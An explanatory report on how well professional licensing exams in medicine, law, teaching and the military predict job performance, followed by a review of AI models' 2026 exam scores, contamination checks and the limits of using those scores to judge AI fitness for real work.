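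The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) owns this exam and employs the lead author, so the concern about conflicts of interest applies here too. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) draws a "straight line" from good exam results to good patient outcomes, a much stronger claim than the data support. ABIM (2025) describes a follow-up study of more than 4,000 hospitalists who took a newer, open-book test with up to 30 questions each quarter. The difference in deaths was again 8%. But that study compared scores with outcomes in the two years before the test, so it shows an association without testing whether scores predict later outcomes.

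The relative figures sound larger than the absolute ones:

| Study and comparison | Outcome | Relative difference | Difference per 1,000 hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abulela and colleagues: one standard deviation higher | Death in hospital | 6% (odds) | 1.6 |
| Gray and colleagues: top against bottom quarter | Death within 7 days | 8.0% | 2.8 |
| Gray and colleagues: top against bottom quarter | Death within 30 days | 3.5% | 3.1 |
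| Gray and colleagues: top against bottom quarter | Readmission within 7 days | 9.3% | 5.2 |
| ABIM: top against bottom quarter, open-book test | Death within 7 days | 8% | 4.1 |

The studies report their effects on different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom quarters lie about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so the national study's 8% difference between them is about 3% per standard deviation. That is roughly half the effect in the Pennsylvania studies.

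An effect of this size matters to a health system, because three deaths per 1,000 stays adds up to 3,000 per million. But it is nearly useless for judging a single doctor. The hospitalists in Gray and colleagues' study averaged 66 of these stays each, and over that many stays the expected difference between a top-quarter and a bottom-quarter doctor is less than a fifth of one death.

### Exam scores against supervisors' judgement

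Gray and colleagues also tested whether supervisors' ratings predicted patient outcomes. At the end of residency, after years of close observation, supervisors rate every doctor on a set of skills called milestones, from medical knowledge to professionalism. Unlike high exam scores, high overall ratings did not go with fewer deaths or readmissions, and neither did high ratings for knowledge alone. Deaths within seven days were 2.7% higher among patients of highly rated doctors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

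Supervisors' ratings of trainee doctors do, however, somewhat predict how patients later rate them. Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025), in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, followed 1,349 doctors into their first year of independent work and analysed 87,885 patient surveys. Doctors with higher ratings for communication received the best possible overall mark from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for those with lower ratings. Ratings for professionalism showed a similar pattern. The sample is a small and not very typical part of the 51,147 trainees the team started with, since most went to work where the survey company collected no data.

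Exam scores are also poor predictors of supervisors' ratings. The review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* reports that, in family medicine research, USMLE scores predicted later exam scores but not milestone ratings. *Pediatric residency milestone performance is not predicted by the United States Medical Licensing Examination Step 2 Clinical Knowledge* reports that scores did not predict milestone ratings at one paediatric programme in Pittsburgh either.

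The weak result in the Nevada study could mean that legal knowledge matters little once a lawyer has enough to pass, or that colleagues are bad at seeing where it matters. If researchers had compared medical exam scores only with supervisors' ratings, they might well have concluded that the exam predicts nothing and missed the link between scores and patient deaths. Nobody has yet compared individual bar scores with a similarly objective outcome in law, such as whether clients win their cases or whether their contracts hold up.

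### Teachers and their pupils' progress

Teaching has a nearly objective measure of job performance, because American states test pupils every year and can link the results to their teachers. Researchers have used North Carolina's unusually complete records to study whether pupils learn more from teachers who scored higher on licensing tests.

Teachers with high test scores may end up in schools with more advantaged children, so simply comparing their pupils' results with those of other teachers' pupils would mislead. Charles Clotfelter, Helen Ladd and Jacob Vigdor (2007), in *Teacher Credentials and Student Achievement*, therefore used ten years of data to compare the progress of the same pupils under different teachers. Pupils made more progress with teachers who had higher test scores, and the benefit was larger in mathematics than in reading. Experience and a regular licence helped as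 well.

Dan Goldhaber's *Everyone's Doing It, but What Does Teacher Testing Tell Us about Teacher Effectiveness?* (2007) also reports a positive relationship between teachers' effectiveness and their scores on some licensing tests. He was mainly concerned with the passing score. Some teachers who passed did little for their pupils, while some who would have failed under a higher passing score were effective.

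These studies use pupils' written test results as the outcome, so they may overstate how well the teaching exam predicts performance at work. A teacher who knows mathematics well can raise children's marks in mathematics, but may not be able to calm a disruptive class or notice that a child is being bullied. Pupils' test results measure those skills only indirectly.

### Why the professions differ

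Much of the contrast between law and medicine comes from what researchers measured. The Nevada lawyers chose the people who rated them, including courtroom judges, and those ratings could depend on whether the rater liked the lawyer. Deaths and pupils' marks do not depend on being liked, and nobody in the medical studies chose which patients would count.

Sample size also matters, especially when the outcome is rare. Suppose 3.5% of patients die, and researchers compare 1,000 patients of high-scoring doctors with 1,000 patients of low-scoring ones. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 8 deaths per 1,000 between the groups, three times the effect that Gray and colleagues found. With a quarter of their 455,120 stays in each group, the typical chance difference falls below 1 per 1,000. A study of a few hundred doctors would probably have missed the effect, and people might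 have wrongly taken that as proof that the exam is useless.

The jobs also differ in how much they depend on what the worker already knows at the moment of acting. A hospitalist who doesn't recognise an unusual pneumonia on the first night may not get another chance to treat it in time. That would fit Gray and colleagues' finding that the relative difference in deaths was larger at seven days than at thirty, although the absolute difference hardly changed. A lawyer who has forgotten a rule of evidence can usually look it up or ask a colleague before the hearing.

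Knowledge still matters when people can look things up. Doctors in ABIM's open-book study could consult any reference while answering, and those with higher scores had fewer patients die. Such an exam presumably measures, in part, whether someone knows what to look for and can apply it to the case.

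## Practical exams and tacit skill

Looking something up helps only a worker who can then act on it, and a practical exam tests that ability directly. In people, practical exams often don't predict job performance much better than written exams do, partly because they have time for only a few tasks, and someone who does one task well may do the next badly. A practical exam is still much better evidence that someone can do a given task, and for AI that is usually the more important question.

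### The main formats

Medicine uses the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Harden developed in the 1970s. Candidates deal with a different problem at each of a series of stations, often with an actor playing the patient. Each station lasts about 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, which covers German-speaking countries. The examiner grades with a checklist, an overall rating or both.

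The Canadian licensing exam of the 1990s had 20 such cases. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues describe how doctors watched each candidate question and examine the patient, using a checklist written for the case. In three or four cases, the doctors also graded communication, for example when a terminally ill patient refused treatment. Candidates lost marks for being condescending or ignoring what the patient said. After seeing a patient, candidates wrote short answers about diagnosis and treatment.

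A written question about the same patient would list the symptoms. At a practical exam station, the candidate has to think to ask about them, use words the patient understands, and decide when the answers are enough to act on.

The bar exam's performance test is closer to a written exam than to a practical one. Graders compare the answers with a list of points from the NCBE and usually score them relative to one another. Candidates have to find the relevant facts in a contradictory file, but they have no client to question or reassure.

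Employers use work sample tests when hiring. A bookkeeping applicant might get a set of accounts with planted errors, and a mechanic might get an engine with a fault. Graders count the errors found or the steps done correctly, or they rate the finished product. These tests can measure manual skill, which the bar exam and multiple-choice tests don't measure.

The German apprenticeship final exam combines several of these elements. Apprentices split their time between a company and a vocational school, and a board appointed by the chamber for their occupation examines them. Employers, employees and teachers sit on the board, which typically marks out of 100, with 50 as a pass. In the German tasks that Staneva and colleagues collected, a metalworker makes a working assembly to a specification, then measures the parts and records whether they are accurate. An office assistant finds files in different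 folders, analyses customer complaints in a spreadsheet, and emails a manager with proposed solutions. Some practical assignments take several hours, so candidates have to plan their work and deal with the consequences of early mistakes.

### What tacit skill is

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but cannot say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out the rule cyclists follow to keep their balance. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and how sharply depends on the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride.

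Tacit skill is ability that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. A written exam can test whether someone knows the rules for a task, but not whether they have the tacit skill to do it. The exam's blueprint may also omit tacit skill, since test makers learn what a job requires largely by asking the people who do it.

The psychologists Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg tried to measure what people pick up at work without formal teaching. Their tests, published in 1985, described a predicament and asked people to rate possible responses. In one, the test-taker is a junior professor who wants tenure and must decide what to prioritize. Later versions gave higher scores to people whose ratings were closer to those of experts. The scores correlated moderately with signs of career success, but had little relation to verbal reasoning among Yale undergraduates. Sternberg and Wagner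 concluded that the tests measured a practical intelligence distinct from the general ability behind IQ scores.

Schmidt and Hunter replied in 1993 that tacit knowledge was just job knowledge, which more able people acquire faster. Linda Gottfredson argued in 2003 that the evidence came from small and highly selected groups. Yale students differ little in reasoning ability, and that narrow range alone would produce a low correlation with a reasoning test. Employers now use many tests in the same format, known as situational judgement tests. When McDaniel and colleagues pooled studies of these tests in 2001, the average corrected correlation with cognitive ability was 0.46. The tests therefore partly measure general ability, but a correlation of that size means they may also measure something else.

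Scenario tests also don't measure tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because picking the best response from a list relies on knowledge that somebody managed to put into words. The tests may capture an occupation's usually unwritten advice, such as when to go over a manager's head, but they cannot show whether the person would stay calm while doing it.

### The US military's comparison of written and hands-on tests

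The largest direct comparison of written and practical tests grew out of a scoring error on the US military's entrance test, which let in 250,000 recruits who did not meet the ability standard between 1976 and 1980. Green and Wigdor (1991) recount in *Measuring Job Competency* that officials had trouble estimating how much this mattered, because nobody could say how a person with a given score would perform on the job. The armed services had checked the entrance test mainly against grades in training, which came mostly from other written tests.

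The Job Performance Measurement project therefore built hands-on tests for a range of military jobs. For their test, Navy machinist's mates, who run a ship's engines, had to read gauges, operate equipment and deal with breakdowns in a real engine room. Each task had 12 to 49 steps, and examiners marked each step as correct or incorrect. The services also gave written job knowledge tests in many of the same jobs.

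The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) lists correlations between written and hands-on test scores for 16 jobs. They range from 0.35 to 0.61 and average 0.47. At the average correlation, about 66 of every 100 people in the top half on the written test would also be in the top half on the hands-on test.

| Job | Correlation between written and hands-on scores |
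|---|---|
| Marine machine-gunner | 0.61 |
| Army administrative specialist | 0.57 |
| Army radio teletype operator | 0.56 |
| Navy radioman | 0.54 |
| Marine rifleman | 0.52 |
| Army medical specialist | 0.46 |
| Navy machinist's mate (engine room) | 0.43 |
| Army military police | 0.37 |
| Army vehicle and generator mechanic | 0.35 |

Written tests were good stand-ins for hands-on tests in office and radio work, where much of the job is handling messages and following procedures. They were worst for mechanics and military police. They were also good stand-ins for machine-gunners, which may still fit the pattern because a Marine infantryman's hands-on test covers much more than shooting. In the riflemen's version, for example, scores on a general aptitude test correlated at 0.51 with land navigation but at only 0.13 with live rifle fire. The shooting score was less reliable, but the gap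 remains wide after correcting for reliability, at about 0.60 for land navigation and 0.19 for live fire.

All these correlations would be higher if the tests were perfectly reliable. The National Research Council calculates that the engine room correlation would rise from 0.43 to 0.55. John Hunter had argued for values as high as 0.80, because he considered knowing how to do something and being able to do it much the same. The Council objects that his figure requires large corrections that depend on strong assumptions. Even with a correlation of 0.55, the written engine room test does not measure a good deal of hands-on skill.

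Supervisors' ratings were a much worse substitute for hands-on tests than written tests were. In the nine Army jobs, ratings correlated with hands-on scores at 0.18 to 0.28, compared with 0.35 to 0.57 for written tests. This fits the finding that exam scores predicted patients' deaths but residency supervisors' ratings did not. However, the National Research Council points out that ratings may also reflect effort and discipline.

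The Air Force also tried a test between these two kinds, in which people explained how they would do a task, often with the equipment in front of them. These interviews correlated with hands-on scores at 0.81 for air traffic controllers but only 0.54 for jet engine mechanics. Polanyi's idea would predict this difference, since controllers, unlike mechanics, work largely by talking. But the interviews also covered some tasks that were too dangerous or expensive to test by hand, which may have lowered the correlations.

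Practice improved hands-on performance at every level of ability. But among 7,093 people in 23 jobs, those with the lowest entrance scores did slightly worse after more than three years on the job than those with the highest scores did in their first year. General ability evidently helps with practical work as well as written tests.

### Why practical exams do not always predict better

In the pooled hiring studies, work samples predict job performance slightly less well than job knowledge tests, and in Nevada the performance test did no better than the rest of the bar exam. Medicine gives a more detailed picture. Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 Canadian doctors through up to their first 12 years of practice, during which regulators judged 696 complaints against them to be valid. The table gives the reliability of each part of the licensing exams, and the difference in the rate of complaints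 for doctors who scored two standard deviations lower:

| Part of the exam | Reliability | Difference in complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Practical: communication | 0.41 | 38% more |
| Practical: questioning and examining patients | 0.66 | 2% fewer (could be chance) |
| Practical: problem solving | 0.54 | 2% more (could be chance) |
| Written: multiple choice | 0.91 | 25% more |
| Written: clinical decisions | 0.64 | 51% more |

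The best predictor was a written test, and of the three practical scores, only communication predicted anything. After adjustment for the written decision score, doctors in the bottom quarter for communication accounted for a further 9.2% of complaints. *Do clinical and communication skills scores on credentialing exams predict potentially inappropriate antibiotic prescribing?* found a similar split on an exam for foreign-trained doctors entering the United States. Doctors with better interpersonal scores were less likely to prescribe antibiotics for colds and similar infections 8 to 15 years into practice, but scores for examining and diagnosing patients were not significantly related to prescribing.

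Studies of students are just as mixed. *Do coursework summative assessments predict clinical performance* (Terry, Hing and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 18 of them from several health professions. OSCE scores accounted for 1.4% to 39.7% of the variation in later clinical performance, and written exams for 3.2% to 29.2%. In one New Zealand study, the OSCE correlated with performance at 0.59 and the better of two written exams at 0.54. In an Australian study, the final written exam had a slightly higher correlation (0.18) than two OSCEs (0.14 and 0.16).

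The military project largely rules out inconsistent grading as an explanation. Two retired machinist's mates independently scored 26 sailors on 11 engine room tasks, and their total scores correlated at 0.99. The National Research Council credits the detailed scoring rules, which left little room for disagreement about any step. Grading a conversation takes more judgement than checking whether someone closed a valve, yet in Canada the communication score was the only practical score that predicted complaints.

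The small number of tasks is a bigger problem. In the engine room, the reliability of a single task was only 0.19, because sailors who did well on one task often did badly on another. More tasks help, according to a standard formula for a test of k similar tasks:

reliability of k tasks = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of one task. A test of eleven tasks has a reliability of (11 × 0.19) / (1 + 10 × 0.19) = 0.72, and reaching 0.80 takes about 18 tasks. A test's correlation with job performance cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so the correlation is at most 0.44 for one engine room task, however realistic, and at most 0.85 for eleven.

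Many OSCEs are too short by this standard. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills and Competencies* reports that most of their reliabilities fall between 0.5 and 0.6, and that they usually need at least four hours of testing. In the review by Terry and colleagues, the two OSCEs that predicted performance best had 18 and 35 stations. Individual stations can also be uninformative. In *Relationships between objective structured clinical examination, computer-based testing, and clinical clerkship performance*, Komasawa, Terasaki and colleagues (2020) followed 94 Japanese medical students into hospital training. Only two of the OSCE's seven components correlated significantly with the students' performance there.

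In hiring studies, the pooled correlations with performance are 0.33 for work samples and 0.40 for job knowledge tests. A rough calculation shows how much of this gap could come from the small number of tasks in work samples. If knowledge tests have a reliability of 0.85, as the Council assumes, a perfectly reliable version would correlate with performance at 0.43. Perfectly reliable work samples would correlate at 0.39 if actual ones are as reliable as the eleven-task Navy test, but at 0.47 if their reliability is only 0.5, like that of many OSCEs. The small number of tasks may therefore explain all of the gap or only part of it, depending on how many tasks the typical work sample has.

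Low reliability cannot explain the Canadian results, though. The communication score was the least reliable but still predicted complaints, while the more reliable score for questioning and examining patients did not.

Narrow samples do not explain those results either, because the Canadian study was large and its doctors' scores varied widely. It included 52 doctors who never passed the practical exam but got a licence anyway because the requirement was new. Narrow samples may have hidden real effects in smaller studies, since the three in Terry and colleagues' review that found no significant relation had only 30, 48 and 50 students.

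Tamblyn and colleagues suspect the choice of questions made the difference, because the written test of clinical decisions asked only about the points in a case where doctors tend to make mistakes that harm patients. They suggest choosing the content of the practical exam the same way. Timing may also matter, because most candidates took the practical exam during their second or third year of hospital training. Their ability to examine patients probably changed a good deal afterwards, while their manner with patients perhaps changed less.

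### Ranking people and showing that a task can be done

Every correlation in this comparison measures how well a test ranks people. A test that ranks people poorly can still be excellent for determining whether someone can do a particular task.

One of the American tasks that Staneva and colleagues collected is moving a stroke patient, paralysed on the right side, from a bed to a wheelchair and back. Nearly every qualified nurse can do this, so testing it would barely help predict which nurses will be better. But a robot would have to be able to do it to take over that part of a nurse's work. Green and Wigdor note that test makers who want to rank people choose tasks of middling difficulty and leave out those that everyone can do. The resulting score ranks people without measuring how much of the job any of them can do.

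The second question matters more for AI because a company considering an AI system for a task needs to know whether the system will do it well enough. The system's rank among human candidates helps only if high-ranking candidates can do the task and AI systems with similar ranks can too. A practical exam that includes the task tests this directly, without either assumption.

To measure how much of a job someone can do, Green and Wigdor recommend drawing the test's tasks from a full list of what the job involves. Someone who can do 70% of a representative sample should then be able to do about 70% of the job, but the sample has to be large. From the National Research Council's engine room data, one can calculate how far a sailor's score is likely to be from the share of steps he would get right across all such tasks. The 95% margin is about 11 percentage points either way with eleven tasks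 and about 38 points with one. Even for a trained person, a single successful demonstration is therefore strong evidence about that task but weak evidence about the rest of the job.

Most of the military tests gave partial credit for each correct step, which works well for ranking people but doesn't show whether they can complete the task. A trucker who does everything right except operate the jack has not changed the tyre, and Green and Wigdor observe that a pilot who cannot land is in serious trouble however well he flies. Suppose that a worker gets each step right 95% of the time and that mistakes are independent. He will complete a 12-step task without a mistake 54% of the time and a 49-step task only 8% of the time, although his partial-credit score would average 95% on both. Mistakes are usually not independent, and some do no harm, so the real gap would be smaller. Still, how often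 a worker or a machine produces a usable result is a better measure of whether it can do the whole task than the share of steps it gets right.

Even a perfect result shows only what the candidate does in test conditions. A doctor who washes her hands at every station of an OSCE may forget to on a busy ward. Terry and colleagues mention the argument that assessors can observe the top level of Miller's scale, "does", only when candidates don't know they are being watched.

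## What AI scores on written exams, and how far to trust the scores

Leading AI systems now answer more than nine in ten questions correctly on multiple-choice exams in medicine, law and finance, far above the pass mark. They also do well on exams written after the systems were trained, so memorised questions cannot explain most of these results. Long written answers in law are harder for them, and scores on these answers vary a lot between systems.

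### Scores in 2026

The usual medical test is MedQA, a public set of questions from the US licensing exam. In September, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave its 1,273 test questions to fourteen models (*From Small to Large*, 2026). Qwen 3.7 Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first place with 94.7%. The lowest score was 67.5%, still above the pass mark of 60%. Human experts score 87%, according to the study. In the same month, Bruce reported that Darwin, a model from OpenEvidence, which makes AI tools for doctors, scored 100% (*OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, 2026). The MedQA questions are widely available online, so a perfect score may be partly due to memorization.

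*XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 171 out of 175 on the multiple-choice part of the 2026 Japanese bar exam. The pass mark was 99, and successful candidates averaged 126. Shin gave the smaller models in the study a searchable collection of statutes, and Claude may have had it too.

Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) gives results on 200 multiple-choice practice questions from the NCBE for the American bar exam. ChatGPT 5.2 got 93.5% right, Gemini 3 Pro 92.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%. Descrybe reports that its own competing product got all 200 right. That comparison deserves little weight because Descrybe sells the product, but the company has no reason to exaggerate its rivals' scores.

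*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on mock exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) certificate, which investment professionals earn by passing three levels. The best scores were 97.6% on Level I and 94.3% on Level II. On Level III, they were 86.4% for multiple choice and 92.0% for written answers, although another AI model graded the written answers.

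Some systems have also outscored the best human candidates. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average top human score on each of four Indian law exams with objective questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports a perfect score on the American law school admission test, which is not a licensing exam.

Several of these exams are now saturated, meaning that the leading systems all score so near the top that the exam can no longer be used to tell them apart. On MedQA, the top four models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study scored between 94.0% and 94.7%, each with a margin of error of more than one percentage point. Not every exam is saturated. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best model in the study scored 83.8%, compared with 90% for human experts. The study didn't include any Claude or Gemini models, so the best available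 score may be higher.

The rise has been fast:

| Exam | Pass mark | Earlier result | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions (MedQA) | 60% | 86% (GPT-4) | 95% (Qwen 3.7 Plus, GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| CFA Level I | 70% | 81% (GPT-4) | 98% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
| CFA Level II | 60% | 70% (GPT-4) | 94% (GPT-5) |
| CFA Level III, written part | 63% (both parts together) | 58% (GPT-4) | 92% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
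| Japanese bar, 2024 multiple-choice paper | 53% | 54% (specially trained GPT-4.1) | 99% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The CFA pass marks come from earlier AI studies. The earlier Japanese result comes from *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026), which appeared in January, nine months before the paper with the Claude result.

AI is changing so fast that a paper's date can mislead. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports an average of 25.6 out of 100 on Japanese bar essays, but it tested 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, so the average applies to that generation of AI.

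### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of bar candidates is old, but people could make the same mistake with any exam score. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400 and gave no source for the percentile. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez looked for one. The NCBE does not publish percentiles for the exam, and the best match was an unofficial conversion from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

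Most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
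| First-time candidates who passed | 48th | 69th | 15th |

Each row compares the same GPT-4 score with a different group of test-takers. A headline about lawyers should have used the last row, which includes only people who passed, because lawyers have to pass the exam. Compared with that group, GPT-4 was about average overall and poor at writing.

The paper's abstract gives 48th for the last group, but its results section gives 45th. A short calculation favors the lower figure. First-time candidates averaged 287.6. If 62% of them scored below 298 and the scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 34. About 30% then fall below 270, the most common passing score. Among the 70% who passed, the share that GPT-4 beat is

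(62 − 30) / 70 = 46%.

GPT-4's scores on the two halves of the exam are more informative than its total. It earned 158 points on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, where first-time candidates averaged about 144. Martínez also doubts the written score, because the grading departed from the NCBE's procedure.

GPT-4's pass is still a sound result. The highest passing score for any state in the 2018 list was 280, and GPT-4 would have passed in every state listed even if its written score had been 18 points lower. The percentile, which got most of the attention, depended on an odd choice of comparison group.

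### Contamination

Contamination is a risk with any published exam, because AI developers train their models on web text that includes many old questions with their answers.

The clearest early example came from programming. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, described a test of GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a site for coding contests. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, it regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. GPT-4's training data ended that month.

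A developer can search its own training data for exam questions. OpenAI took three random strings of 50 characters from each question and looked for exact matches. AI Snake Oil objected that this would miss a copy with different names and numbers. Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they search public text instead. *From KMMLU-Redux to Pro* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) checked questions from Korean licensing exams against a large public collection of web pages and found no matches. This makes it less likely that models were trained on the questions but doesn't rule it out, because developers also use other sources.

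Another approach is to test the model itself. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer choices from a question and told it to reconstruct the question. The best models managed this for about a quarter of the questions. Some of these successes may be good guesses, since four unusual drug names can give away the subject. On average, models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. If memory caused that whole difference, it would add only about

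0.25 × 7.4 = 2 points

to a typical overall score. The true figure could be larger, because a model may remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

The best evidence comes from exams that did not exist when the model was trained, because their questions cannot have been in the training data. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) reports results for several models released before Spain's January 2026 specialty exams in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best model answered 94.8% of the questions correctly. That is as high as the scores on old public questions, so having seen the questions in training is not the main reason models score high on multiple-choice exams.

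*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes the most careful test of AI on essays, a mock Thai bar exam from early 2026. Three bar examiners wrote new questions, and 42 law students and practitioners and eight AI models answered them. The team copied the AI answers into the same booklets as the human ones, and the examiners did not know that AI was taking part. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 out of 30 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, all above the pass mark of 15. The other five models failed, as did 27 of the 42 people. The people averaged 12, and the best of them scored 21.

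A model can't recall the answers to a new exam, but it may have trained on thousands of similar questions. AI Snake Oil argues that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. Training on similar questions therefore makes the score a weaker guide to how well the model would do unfamiliar work. It doesn't make the score unfair as an exam result, because human candidates also practise on old papers.

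### Where scores still drop

Korean licensing exams were a good test of AI models' local knowledge in mid-2025. KMMLU-Pro, a benchmark by Hong and colleagues, has 2,822 questions from the latest exams for 14 licences, including doctor, lawyer, patent attorney, accountant and customs broker. Most licences require at least 60% overall and 40% in every subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 12 of the 14 exams, more than any other model. OpenAI's o1 had a slightly higher average score but passed only 10, because a model that is strong overall can still fail an exam on one weak subject. The leading models did well in medicine and badly in law, where much of the content is specific to Korea.

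Accounting results were in between. KMMLU-Pro includes three tax and accounting licensing exams, one of which is the Korean equivalent of the certified public accountant exam. The best model failed only two exams in the whole benchmark, so it passed at least one of these three.

Newer results suggest that the strongest models have largely closed the gap in local law, at least in multiple choice. Claude Opus 5.5's near-perfect result in Japan came on an exam about Japanese law. Small models still have the problem. The 27-billion-parameter model that Shin built for Japanese law answered only 62 of 120 questions correctly on the patent attorney exam, where the pass mark is about 78, even though it could search the statutes. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and a rough measure of its size.)

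Taiwan is a less clear case. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2, reached the standard for lawyers, but none reached the standard for judges and prosecutors. Candidates for either qualification answer the same questions, but the subject weightings and required standards differ. AI models graded the written answers.

AI is also weak on knowledge that rarely appears on the web. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tested an open model with 31 billion parameters on the American exam for nuclear reactor operators. The model scored 51.94% without extra training. The paper attributes this partly to the model's size and partly to the fact that most of the relevant text is in regulators' and manufacturers' documents. A larger model would probably do better, but it would still lack facts that were missing from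 its training data.

In the Spanish exams, the odds of a correct answer were about a third as high for questions with images as for other questions. At that ratio, a model that got 95% of the text questions right would get about 86% of the image questions right. The models tested on those exams are now about a year old. KMMLU-Pro gives little evidence either way, because it replaces images with text where possible.

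Removing the answer choices lowers scores much more. When Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with medical questions, the average score of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of the drop may come from the questions, since a question written for four choices may have other reasonable answers once the choices are gone. But the choices also help a model with partial knowledge find the right answer, and doctors don't get a list of four possible diagnoses with each patient.

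Models' scores differ most on long legal answers. *GPBam* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 81 unpublished cases from a German course that prepares students for the state law exam. The model gets about 900 words of facts and must find the relevant law and write a complete legal opinion. The course's own solutions average 7,080 words and cite 52 legal provisions. Claude Opus 5 scored 76 out of 100, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67, and the next best model scored 44. The median was 30. *GPBam* found no sign that any model had memorised the solutions. The longest run of words shared by an answer and the course's solution to the same case was typically seven words, compared with five for the solution to an unrelated case.

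A score of 76 is hard to interpret. A score of 100 represents the course's solution, which is presumably longer and more thorough than most students could write in the exam. Three AI models did the grading, and AI graders can be wrong. In 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model took the entrance exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal under the same rules as the human candidates. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models got satisfactory scores on the multiple-choice part, but none passed the written judgment. AI graders often disagreed with the official examiners about the answers.

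Human graders disagree too. In the Thai study, all three examiners graded a sample of the answers, and on three of those answers one examiner gave 1 or 2 points out of 10 where the others gave 6 to 8. They disagreed about how much to deduct when an answer reached the right conclusion but left out a key provision. With only three questions, the total also depends a good deal on which ones come up. GPT-5.4 Pro got 7 points on each of two questions but 2 on the other, which was about who is liable for a partnership's debts.

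### What a high score establishes

A high score on a fresh exam is good evidence that an AI system has broad professional knowledge and can apply it to short, well-defined problems. A single model from early 2025 met the standard for 12 of the 14 Korean licences, when hardly any person holds even two.

This knowledge seems to help with longer work as well. Al Zubaer and colleagues also tested how accurately each model could recite German statutes from memory, and the results correlated at 0.92 with the scores for legal opinions. The correlation does not prove that knowledge produces good opinions, because better models probably both know more law and reason better. When the researchers gave seven models the text of the provisions that the solution cited, scores rose by only 2 to 6 points, so having the right statutes does not turn a weak model into a strong one.

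Correct answers are also cheap. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical tests, a thousand of them cost $3.29 from GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.32 from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was about one point less accurate.

At 94.7% accuracy, about one answer in 19 is wrong, and a user still has to find the wrong ones. Descrybe examined the 52 wrong bar exam answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found that 49 came with confident reasoning and no sign of doubt.

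## Why the human link between exam and job may not hold for AI

A person's exam score helps predict their job performance partly because it tends to accompany experience and traits the exam doesn't test. Someone who has passed the medical exams has usually also spent years with patients, and the diligence that helped them study also helps them on the ward. An AI system learns mostly from text, so it can have a doctor's knowledge without any practice at a doctor's work. Exam scores may therefore relate to job performance differently in AI than in people, and we can only find out how from evidence about AI.

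### What exam writers take for granted

Exam writers look for questions that separate candidates, so they leave out what nearly every candidate can do. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave VentureBeat an example from zoology. Every student knows that an animal is born, lives for a while and dies, so no biology exam tests it, but nobody could run a barnyard without knowing it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) mentions a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is no evidence that an AI model can handle awkward numbers.

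The bar exam doesn't test whether people know that animals die, and today's AI systems do know this. But the exam also doesn't test whether a lawyer notices that a page is missing from the file, or asks the client again when the story has changed. Law schools and employers can assume a good deal of this in people who have got as far as taking the exam.

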